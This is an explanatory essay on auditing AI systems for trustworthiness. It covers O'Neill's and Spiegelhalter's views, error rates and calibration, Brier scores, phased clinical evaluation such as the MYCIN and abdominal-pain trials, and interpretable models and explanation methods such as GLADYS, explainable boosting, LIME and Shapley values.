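# How to judge whether an AI system deserves trust: auditing accuracy, fairness, explanations and training data

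## What it means to show that an AI system deserves trust

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help make decisions about people, and many more people ask chatbots questions. Auditing such a system means checking it against stated claims, expectations or standards. The auditor may be a regulator, a research group, a journalist or a team at the company that built the system. The evidence may include test results, logs of past use, documentation and the training data, meaning the examples the system learned from. An audit is meant to establish whether a system is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves trust, which is separate from whether people actually trust it.

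### Trust and trustworthiness

In the TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that institutions are wrong to aim for more trust. O'Neill calls this "a stupid aim", pointing out that the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. People do better to trust only the trustworthy, and in daily life they decide this case by case. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. The judgement depends on whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Since trust is for the other party to give, an institution can only be trustworthy and provide usable evidence that it is.

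Audit is one source of that evidence. Speaking to auditors in 2009, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill linked audit to trust only indirectly. A good audit supports trustworthiness and exposes the lack of it, which gives people reasons to trust or to refuse. Opinion polls do not provide such reasons. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures do not help a patient judge a particular doctor. Likewise, a survey of public trust in AI does not help anyone judge a particular system. O'Neill also warned that sound evidence can be useless to the people who need it. Her example is a medical consent form that protects the hospital from liability but that the patient cannot follow.

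Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be trustworthy. Hatherley, in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), argues that trusting someone involves more than relying on them, because it assumes the right kind of motive, and AI systems have no goodwill towards anyone. On this view, a doctor can rely on a diagnostic program as one relies on a bridge, but it is a mistake to speak of trusting it. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on clinical judgement, accepts the premise but adopts a less demanding definition from Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while reducing the monitoring of whatever makes it reliable. That definition is enough for an auditor, who has to say when less monitoring would be justified. An audit can measure a machine's competence and reliability, but it also has to cover the honesty and motives of the people who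 build and sell it.

Researchers still use the word "trustworthiness" loosely. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two conferences on AI and society, found no unified concept, but a mix of technical, psychological, ethical and social meanings that sometimes conflict. It therefore helps to name the task and the respect in which a system is supposed to deserve trust, as O'Neill does with the teacher.

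### Claims by a system and claims about it

The statistician David Spiegelhalter applied O'Neill's argument to algorithms. In *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he said that people should expect trustworthy claims both by a system and about it, a distinction he repeated in *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020). A claim by a system is an output that somebody may act on, such as that an applicant has a 50% chance of defaulting on a loan. A claim about a system comes from people, typically its developer or seller, such as "our product predicts default with 80% accuracy". The two can fail separately. A product may perform as well overall as advertised and still give a worthless answer for an applicant unlike any it was tested on, or its outputs may be sensible while its seller exaggerates what they are good for.

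Publishing more information does not by itself make either kind of claim checkable. Spiegelhalter adopts O'Neill's demand for "intelligent openness", which requires information to be accessible, intelligible, useable and assessable. He illustrated this with a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The tree had so many branches that a reader could see them all and still hardly understand the prediction.

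### Five principles, and one that Spiegelhalter missed

For a list of what developers owe the public, Spiegelhalter turned to an existing document, written mostly by university computer scientists. Diakopoulos, Friedler, Arenas and colleagues, in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, set out five principles:

- Responsibility: people harmed by a decision have a visible route to redress, and a named person inside the organisation has the job of putting things right.
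- Explainability: the developer can explain decisions, and the data behind them, to those affected in non-technical terms.
- Accuracy: the developer identifies and records sources of error and uncertainty, so that others can understand the expected and the worst case.
- Auditability: interested third parties can probe and review the system's behaviour, with documentation, a technical interface for queries and terms of use that permit the exercise.
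- Fairness: decisions do not create discriminatory or unjust effects across groups such as races or sexes.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes auditability from explainability. It defines auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes around it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation, whether or not anybody can explain how the system works. For example, a lender that keeps full logs and lets outsiders submit test applications has an auditable system even if its model is opaque.

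People call algorithms unfair for reasons that the fairness principle does not cover. Spiegelhalter's group adapted a model into an online "heart age" calculator, which 2.9 million people used in three days. Many complained that it ignored exercise, which it did because the doctors' database behind the model had no data on physical fitness. This complaint is not about race or sex, and comparing error rates between groups would not reveal the problem.

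Spiegelhalter added a question about impact to the five principles: what are the benefits and harms in actual use? The implied criticism is a little unfair to the original document, which asks developers to write a social impact statement and revisit it during design, before launch and after launch. But the statement covers harms and who is responsible for them. It does not require developers to show that decisions turn out better with the algorithm than without it, so a hospital could satisfy all five principles with a program that its doctors ignore. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), a later synthesis, has the same gap. Its six requirements add human oversight, privacy and security to the earlier themes, but do not include measured benefit.

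### What to ask of a whole system and of a single output

Spiegelhalter turned these principles into two sets of questions. For the algorithm in general, he would ask what its empirical basis is, how well the training set represents the population on which the system will be used, and which inputs usually have the most influence. He would also ask for the results of digital, laboratory and field tests, a sequence modelled on the phases of drug trials. His example of good practice was Predict, a tool that estimates survival after breast cancer surgery. Its makers based it on a regression analysis of 3,700 women and validated it on three independent datasets. They also explained it at five levels, from a verbal gist to the mathematics and code, because patients and statisticians need different amounts of detail.

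Judging a single output raises different questions: what drove the conclusion, how different inputs would have changed it, whether the case is within the system's competence, and how confident the conclusion is. GLADYS, a program for diagnosing stomach pain, illustrates how a system can fully answer the first two. It gave points for and against a peptic ulcer. In the case that Spiegelhalter presented, pain relieved by food added 4 points and a history of less than a year took away 8. The evidence came to 28 points for and 12 against. The program had started from minus 8 because 30% of patients had an ulcer, so it finished at plus 8, which it converted into a probability of 68%. A doctor can see that the probability would have been higher without the deduction for a short history. The arithmetic cannot show whether this patient resembles the patients from whom the weights came, so judging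 whether the case is within the program's competence requires knowledge of the data.

### Error rates in a sample of 100 loan applicants

Most of the numbers in an audit come from one small table. Suppose a lender has records of 330 past borrowers and knows who repaid. It sets aside 100 of them at random as the test set, and the system learns only from the other 230, the training data. The lender keeps the two sets separate because a system that only memorized the 230 answers would get all of them right but might be useless for new borrowers.

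The system then flags those among the 100 whom it predicts will default. Comparing the flags with what happened gives a confusion matrix:

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 24 |
| Not flagged | 8 (false negatives) | 68 (true negatives) | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of the group that truly has the property in question, is 20%. The system was right about 12 defaulters and 68 repayers, so its accuracy is 80%. A rule that ignored the applicants and never flagged anybody would also have been right 80 times, but the accuracy figure alone does not show this. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) warns that a single accuracy figure, without measures of uncertainty or robustness, can give a misleading picture of reliability.

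Two other rates describe the mistakes, and they are easy to mix up because both count the same 12 people. The false positive rate is the share of people without the property whom the system wrongly flags, which is 12 of the 80 who repaid, or 15%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is 12 of 24, or 50%. A good borrower can use the false positive rate to judge the risk of a wrongful refusal, while a loan officer can use the false discovery rate to judge how likely it is that a flagged applicant would have repaid.

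The false discovery rate depends on the base rate as well as the system's error rates. Suppose that in a recession 40 of 100 applicants default, and the system still catches 60% of defaulters and wrongly flags 15% of repayers. It then flags 24 defaulters and 9 repayers, so the false discovery rate drops from 50% to 27% although the system has not changed. A figure measured on one population may therefore not hold for another.

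The lender can also change the threshold for flagging a borrower. A stricter threshold spares more good borrowers but lets more defaulters through. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Diakopoulos calls choosing how to balance these errors an essential value judgement, since they affect different people. He cites a Boston man who could not work until the authorities cleared up a false positive that had marked his driving licence as fraudulent.

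Many systems give a probability rather than just a flag, and calibration is how closely these probabilities match observed frequencies. If the system gave each of the 24 flagged applicants a 50% chance of default, it was well calibrated for them, since 12 defaulted. With so few people, 10 or 14 defaults would also have been consistent with a 50% chance. If it had given each of them a 90% chance, the table above would be the same, but the probabilities would be far too high, and a lender that used them to set interest rates would overcharge.

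The same thing happens with real data. Spiegelhalter trained several methods on 70% of a database of 1,309 Titanic passengers and tested them on the other 30%. A simple decision tree predicted survival with 81% accuracy, and a random forest, which combines many trees, reached 80%. Giving every passenger a 39% chance of survival, which in effect predicts that everyone dies, scored 64%. The accuracy figures do not show that the tree's probabilities were well calibrated while the forest's were very overconfident. The tree's lead was also not secure. When Spiegelhalter redrew the test set at random thousands of times, the tree came first in only 63% of the draws.

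### What an auditor can reach

Whether an outsider can repeat such checks depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations work this way. Grey-box access adds the scores or probabilities behind the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it acquired in training) and its intermediate computations. If the lender's system returns only "flag" or "no flag", a black-box auditor who knows the actual outcomes can rebuild the confusion matrix but cannot test calibration, which requires the probabilities.

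"Grey-box" has no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, uses the term for someone who has a deployed system's logs and prompts but not the model's internals. Even access to the internals doesn't give an auditor everything they might want. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to code, documentation, data and the developer's internal evaluation results. In the lending case, only outside-the-box access would show who the 230 training borrowers were.

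### How a large language model differs from a risk score

The lender's system answers one question about one kind of person, and the right answer eventually becomes known. A large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind today's chatbots, produces open-ended text. The Royal Statistical Society describes LLMs as complex statistical models, trained on vast quantities of text, that repeatedly predict the next word in a sequence. An LLM asked to summarise a medical record might get the dose right, leave out an allergy and cite an article that does not exist, and that reply does not fit in any single cell of a confusion matrix. An auditor can still measure error rates and calibration by restricting the test to questions with one correct answer, but the results apply only to such questions.

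The same LLM can also be used for many purposes, such as marking essays and explaining tax rules, so there is no single population for its data to represent and no single base rate. The Royal Statistical Society complains that benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, are often narrow and do not reflect what people actually use these systems for.

An LLM's training data is also much harder to audit than the lender's 230 records, which one person could read in a day. Nobody could read all the text behind an LLM, and the Society notes that datasets of that size generally have no public description. This makes Spiegelhalter's question about competence much harder to answer, because an auditor cannot easily tell which requests resemble the training data. Users get little help from the output. In the Society's judgement, most tools of this type have no natural way to express uncertainty or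 to signal that a request lies outside their competence, and their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones.

The views that follow differ on which evidence should count most. Some researchers would rely most on trials in real use, because a lender's test set cannot show whether lending improved. Others would first inspect the system's reasons, so that a refused applicant can see and contest them. Still others start with the training data and ask whom those 230 borrowers represented. Another group cares most about who does the checking and wants outsiders to examine the system, because the lender chose both the test and the figures it published. Some critics doubt that any audit is enough to settle whether a system deserves trust.

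## The view that trials in real use should decide

Drug regulators require trials in patients before they approve a medicine, even if its maker can explain how it ought to work. Spiegelhalter and some medical researchers would hold AI systems to a similar standard.

Supporters of this view draw much of their case from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials proved them wrong. Supporters argue that if doctors accept aspirin and lithium because of their results, they should not reject an accurate program merely because nobody can follow its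 reasoning.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) think current methods of explanation are unlikely to fulfil the common hope that they will win clinicians' trust and make an AI system's decisions about individual patients transparent. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation, meaning tests on data from the developer's own setting and from elsewhere, and warn against making explainability a condition of clinical use. They ask for less than Spiegelhalter does, since a model can pass external validation on stored records before any doctor has used it. Spiegelhalter also sees a place for explanations, but wants researchers to test their effects along with everything else, because an explanation may confuse or mislead.

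His scheme has four phases, parallel to those for drugs. He adapted it from *Designing Medical Informatics Research and Library—Resource Projects to Increase What Is Learned* (1994), in which Stead, Haynes and colleagues advised developers to state a testable hypothesis and split complex projects into modules they could evaluate separately.

| Phase | Drugs | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety: first tests in people | Digital testing: performance on stored cases |
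| 2 | Proof of concept: estimates of efficacy in selected patients | Laboratory testing: comparison with experts, tests with users |
| 3 | Randomised trials against existing treatment | Field testing: controlled trials of impact |
| 4 | Surveillance for long-term side effects | Routine use: monitoring for problems |

### Phase one: digital testing

A digital test is cheap and quick, and it can weed out bad systems before they reach anyone. For systems that give probabilities, Spiegelhalter measures performance with the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

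Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability given to case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In his Titanic example, the simple decision tree gave everyone with the title "Mr" a 16% chance of survival. A man in that group who drowned adds 0.16², or about 0.03, to the sum. A survivor like Karl Dahl, a third-class passenger who climbed into a lifeboat, adds 0.84², or about 0.71. The score therefore rises much more when a prediction is confident and wrong.

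The tree's average Brier score was 0.139, while giving everybody the overall survival rate of 39% scored 0.232. About 36% of the test passengers survived, and each of them adds 0.61² to the second total, while each of the others adds 0.39². The weighted average is 0.36 × 0.372 + 0.64 × 0.152, or about 0.23. The Brier score can also distinguish between systems that are equally accurate. A second tree, which Spiegelhalter had deliberately allowed to grow too many branches, was right exactly as often as the simple one but had a worse score of 0.150.

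The same arithmetic can test calibration. If an event with a stated probability p happens with probability p, its expected contribution to the score is p(1 − p). Averaging this over all cases gives the score expected if a system's probabilities were right. For the constant guess, this is 0.39 × 0.61, or 0.238. It actually scored 0.232, which is slightly better, so the guess was a little too cautious. An overconfident system scores worse than its probabilities imply, as the random forest did.

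The simple tree's lead of 0.003 over the next-best method, an average of several neural networks at 0.142, might be luck. Spiegelhalter checked by bootstrapping. He drew a new sample of the same size from the test set, with replacement, so that some passengers appeared more than once and others not at all. He ranked the methods on that sample, then repeated the process thousands of times. The simple tree came first in 63% of the samples, the averaged neural network in 23% and the random forest in 8%. Because every method is tested on the same passengers in each sample, this is fairer than comparing separate margins of error. But it ranks only the models he had already trained. To rank the methods that produced them, he would have had to resample the training data too and rebuild each model every time.

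Bootstrapping cannot correct for a test set that differs from the people the system will later be used on. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) suggests that this can matter a great deal. It compared studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool on new patients at the site where it was developed than at an independent centre. It was also three times higher when developers evaluated their own tool than when outsiders did. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15), but both suggest that tools appear more accurate in less independent tests.

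### Phase two: laboratory testing

A laboratory test compares the system with people on prepared cases. Experts often disagree about the right answer, and they may judge a computer differently from a colleague. The developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, faced both problems. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, specialists in two early studies approved about 75% of its advice. They knew they were judging a program, and evidence from the first study suggested that they held it to different and perhaps stricter criteria than they would apply to a human consultant. No one knew what approval rating a good specialist would have received.

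Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by blinding the judges. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary, and the team ran MYCIN on the same summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, making ten prescriptions per case, and put them all in a standard format and a random order. Eight outside specialists then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

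The judges found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist received 50 favourable ratings out of 80 and MYCIN received 52, so it is fair to conclude that MYCIN performed at specialist level, but not that it beat the specialists. Stanford's own experts could not reach the earlier 75% under the blinded conditions, which made that result look less disappointing for an expert program.

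Yu and colleagues also checked whether the drugs would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. A program could do well on this measure alone by recommending every drug. Neither MYCIN nor the doctors who had treated the patients missed a treatable organism, but those doctors had given two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

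The study used only ten cases, chosen because they were hard, so it could not show how MYCIN would perform on an ordinary ward. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept it and whether patients would benefit. Laboratory tests can also have more basic flaws. Spiegelhalter cites a 2018 comparison of doctors with a diagnostic system from the company Babylon. Critics in *The Lancet* objected to its selected cases and lack of statistical testing, and argued that one doctor's poor performance had influenced the result, though they commended the company for doing the study at all.

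Doing the phases in order makes it easier to tell why users reject a program. The MYCIN team reasoned that if a program has given expert-level advice in the laboratory and its users then reject it, the trouble probably lies in how it communicates or in the hardware. Without the laboratory result, bad advice would be just as likely an explanation.

### Phase three: choosing a randomised design

Field trials compare what happens with and without the system, which is assigned at random. Random assignment tends to balance the groups even on differences that nobody has thought to measure, which a before-and-after study cannot do. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared diagnosis and decisions at eight centres before and after a computer system was introduced, with 16,737 patients in all. Even with so many patients, any other change in the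 hospitals between the two periods could have affected the results. Liu and colleagues also objected that each centre had followed a different protocol, so that the project amounted to eight separate studies.

The simplest design randomises individuals, which suits a tool that people use on their own, such as a "heart age" calculator. Researchers tested an earlier calculator than the one that drew complaints about exercise. They randomly assigned more than 3,000 people to the calculator, a conventional risk score or neither. After 12 months, risk had fallen most in the heart-age group and least in the group given neither.

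Randomising individual patients works less well when one doctor treats patients in both groups. The doctor may remember the program's advice and apply it to patients who are meant to go without it, which makes the program look less useful than it is. Researchers can reduce this effect, called contamination, by randomising whole clusters, such as doctors, wards or hospitals, although doctors in different clusters may still share the advice.

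Cluster randomisation makes a trial less precise than randomising the same number of patients individually, because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment and so provide less independent information. If each doctor sees m patients and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of the result grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 130 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 3.6. A trial of 5,200 patients would then be about as informative as one that randomised 1,450 patients individually. Analysts who ignore this correlation will overstate the precision of their results.

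In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the system and switches to it at a randomly chosen time, until all of them have it. Spiegelhalter suggests this design when conditions are likely to change over time. If admissions are falling everywhere, for instance, researchers can compare sites that have switched with those still waiting in the same month. The design also suits an organisation that has already decided to introduce the system but can't install it everywhere at once.

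### The abdominal pain trial

Spiegelhalter's main example of a field trial (Wellwood and colleagues, 1992) tested a program for diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. Earlier evidence on such programs conflicted. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported 91.8% accuracy in 304 patients, against 79.6% for the most senior clinician on each case. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) tested two programs on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found accuracies of 48% to 62%, against 65% for clinicians. Sutton concluded that such systems had "no useful role" in diagnosing the condition.

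The trial ran for 29 months and randomised 40 junior doctors in accident and emergency. Twelve worked as usual, and another twelve filled in a structured form that required them to record an initial diagnosis. Eight used the form and the program, and the last eight used both and also attended monthly meetings for feedback on their performance. Together they saw 5,193 patients.

The program was poor by the standards of phase one. Its accuracy was 64%, and fewer than half of its appendicitis diagnoses were correct. It was also clumsy to use, and doctors who had it used it for only half of their eligible patients. Its answer arrived before they made their own diagnosis in just 39% of cases, and it very rarely corrected a wrong initial diagnosis. Yet admissions and surgery fell by more than 45% among patients with non-specific pain, meaning pain for which doctors find no particular disease.

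According to Spiegelhalter, the forms and the computer changed the junior doctors' habits. Because they had to commit to a diagnosis, they recognised non-specific pain more often and admitted fewer of these patients, which led to fewer operations.

Liu and colleagues, whose team included Wellwood, later reanalysed the results for all patients, counting each one in the group to which chance had assigned the doctor, whether or not the doctor had used the program:

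| What doctors had | Patients | Admitted | Operations that found nothing to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1,610 | 42.8% | 1.9% |
| Forms | 1,598 | 38.2% | 1.5% |
| Forms and program | 986 | 38.5% | 1.2% |
| Forms, program and feedback | 999 | 34.2% | 1.2% |

The effect is much smaller here than the 45% for non-specific pain. Admissions fell by a fifth between the first group and the last, too much to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the differences in needless operations. The computer's contribution is also doubtful. In the table, admissions dropped when doctors got the forms and dropped again with the feedback meetings, but adding the program to the forms made no visible difference. If the trial had compared only the full package with ordinary practice, people would probably have credited the program. Liu and colleagues estimated that, under their assumptions,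 a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer.

Supporters of field trials can fairly cite this case, although it does little to recommend the algorithm. A hospital relying on Sutton's accuracy figures would have rejected the whole package, and one relying on the 1972 figures would have bought a computer when paper forms might have produced most of the benefit. But it took four groups to find this out. A field trial measures the effect of everything that came with the system, so researchers who want to know which part worked have to plan for that from the start.

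### Phase four: monitoring in routine use

The enthusiasm that sustains a system during a trial may fade when the trial ends. In 1987 seven health districts in north-west England introduced computer-aided diagnosis of abdominal pain on a trial basis. *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) records that only two still used it routinely after a year, despite good reports from elsewhere.

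Monitoring can detect this sort of decline, as well as rare failures that a trial was too small to reveal. Spiegelhalter says developers of clinical systems should keep the medical knowledge current, look for near misses and make sure that a failure does no harm, a list he takes from Ted Shortliffe, who designed the first MYCIN evaluation. But monitoring is weak evidence of benefit, because once everyone has the system there is nobody left to compare with.

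Few developers seem to get this far. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) reviewed 275 publications on AI in health care. Only 13 recorded any effect on workflow or process, only four contained a formal economic evaluation, and few covered monitoring after deployment. The selection procedure favoured publications that mentioned prospective or randomised evaluation, implementation or economic value, so such evidence may well be even rarer in the wider literature.

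### Objections, replies and reporting standards

Cost is the most familiar objection. Liu and colleagues found that specialists in medical computing widely believed randomised trials had only a limited role in evaluating information technology. The effect was plain in their own review, where only one of 15 candidate studies of impact, Wellwood's, met their standard. They replied that researchers had already run many randomised trials of non-drug technologies, and that no other design deals with unknown differences between groups. Researchers have since run randomised trials of mammography software and LLMs, so they are clearly feasible. Not every program needs a trial, though. One makes sense for a system that many hospitals are about to buy, but much less for a minor scheduling tool. Stead and colleagues accepted qualitative studies where more definitive quantitative ones are impractical.

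Delay is also a drawback, because people who might benefit from a good system have to wait. A stepped-wedge trial partly addresses this by using the wait that would happen anyway during a gradual roll-out. It does not help when the system is ready for everyone on the same day.

A harder problem is that AI systems change. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that a machine-learning model can adapt to new data and so respond differently to the same input over time. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but the developer of an LLM might replace it several times in the 29 months that Wellwood's trial took. Researchers can freeze one version for the trial, but that version may no longer be on sale when they report the results. If they instead test the service as its developer updates it, the result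 is an average over several versions and may not apply to the next one. The four phases allow a compromise, in which researchers repeat the cheap digital and laboratory tests after every update and run a new field trial only when the system or its use has changed substantially. That seems sensible, but it relies on the early phases to catch harmful changes, and the abdominal pain studies give little reason to trust that they will.

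Reporting standards make it easier to see what a study has established, though they cannot make anyone run a trial. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or evaluate a prediction model, whether they use ordinary regression or machine learning. PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether flaws in such a study have biased its results, and whether the results apply to the people they care about. Both deal mainly with phase one evidence, while CONSORT-AI covers reporting of randomised trials. Evans (2026) reviewed the many guidelines for data-driven clinical decision support and found limitations in how they cover the involvement of health professionals. In Wellwood's trial, the doctors' behaviour accounted for most of the benefit.

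## The view that a system's reasons must be open to inspection

A field trial can show whether borrowers or patients do better on average when an organisation uses a system, but not why a lender refused a particular borrower or whether the reason was a mistake. Some researchers therefore think people should rely on a system for serious decisions only if they can follow why it gives the answers it does. They disagree about whether to build interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow how each input changes the output, or to keep complex models and explain their outputs afterwards.

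### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a mid-1990s US project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

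The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

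The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma was protective. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they only had to change one weight to correct it.

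Digital testing would not have caught this error. A test set from the same hospitals contains the same pattern, so a model that treats asthma as protective scores better on it. A field trial might have caught the error, but only after some asthmatic patients had been sent home.

### How the GLADYS score works

GLADYS, the program for diagnosing stomach pain, is simple enough to check by hand. These are all the points in the case that Spiegelhalter presented:

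| Evidence for a peptic ulcer | Points | Evidence against | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vomits, then eats within three hours | 5 | History of less than a year | −8 |
| Pain relieved by food | 4 | No waterbrash (sudden fluid in the mouth) | −3 |
| Family history of ulcer | 4 | No seasonal effect | −1 |
| Smoker | 4 | | |
| Woken at night | 3 | | |
| Pain in the upper middle abdomen | 3 | | |
| Episodic pain | 2 | | |
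| Can point to the site of the pain | 2 | | |
| Abdominal pain | 1 | | |
| Total | 28 | Total | −12 |

With the starting score of −8, the total comes to 8, or a 68% probability of an ulcer.

The numbers fit a scale on which the score is ten times the natural logarithm of the odds. Since 30% of patients had an ulcer, the odds before any evidence were 3 to 7. The logarithm of 3/7 is −0.847, so the starting score is −8.47, or −8 after rounding. The probability for a given score is 1/(1 + e^(−score/10)). With the unrounded starting score, the final score is 7.53 and the probability is 68%.

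On this scale, each point multiplies the odds by about 1.1. A patient who knows that the pain began two years ago can therefore see that the record is wrong and roughly how much the mistake matters. If a longer history neither added nor subtracted points, the score would be 16 and the probability about 83%.

Because the score is simple, being woken at night adds 3 points whether or not food relieves the pain. If the two symptoms usually occur together, the score may count the same evidence twice.

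### Additive models and the explainable boosting machine

GLADYS gives a fixed number of points for each finding. A generalised additive model extends the idea to inputs such as age by replacing the fixed points with a curve:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here β₀ is the starting score, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the number of points for the patient's value on input j. The function g converts the expected outcome to the score's scale, usually by taking the logarithm of the odds when the outcome is yes-or-no. In the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built two decades after the original project, age contributed about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those 85 and over.

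The explainable boosting machine, from Microsoft Research, is a modern version. It learns its curves by boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by those before it. Each tree uses only one input, so the software can add up all the trees for age, for example, and draw them as a single graph. The model then adds terms for a limited number of pairs of inputs, which people can read as heat maps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the explanations of individual predictions are exact, because each prediction is the sum of these contributions. Amsterdam tried such a model for screening welfare applications.

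The newer pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each of its 46 inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs. It again associated asthma with lower risk, and the researchers could delete that term or redraw its graph. They also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared protective, and suspected the same cause. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Normal rates had been entered in the database as zero.

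Finding all of these errors required someone with medical knowledge to notice that the graphs looked strange. An interpretable model makes them visible, but a reader who did not know how hospitals treat asthma might have accepted the asthma graph as a medical discovery.

### Finding the influential inputs of a complex model

People who want to keep using complex models have several ways to find out which inputs mattered, the simplest of which is permutation importance. The analyst measures a model's accuracy on a test set, shuffles one column so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures again. If shuffling income reduces a lender's accuracy from 80% to 74%, the importance of income is 6 percentage points. This describes the model as a whole, not its decision about a particular applicant. It can also mislead when inputs overlap. If the data include both salary and tax paid,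 the model may remain fairly accurate when either one is shuffled, so both look unimportant.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, runs the complex model on them, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Copies closer to the real applicant count for more. The idea is that even a very complicated function looks fairly straight over a short distance. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) shows how to turn the resulting slope into a contribution by multiplying it by the gap between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the predicted risk of default falls by 0.02 for each extra £1,000 of income, and the applicant earns £10,000 less than average. Income then adds 0.2 to the predicted risk. The result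 depends on how the analyst generates the copies and how quickly their weight falls with distance.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. For a model with a set N of n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output given only those inputs. If the inputs are added one at a time, the value assigned to i is the average change in the output when i is added, taken over all possible orders.

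Suppose a model gives an output of 0.2 with neither of two inputs, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both:

| Order of arrival | Change due to A | Change due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A receives 0.4 and B receives 0.2, which together account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Alone, A would have added 0.3 and B 0.1. The remaining 0.2 comes from having both, and the method splits it equally between them. In a purely additive score such as GLADYS, the order in which findings are considered makes no difference, so each finding's share is the change it makes to the score.

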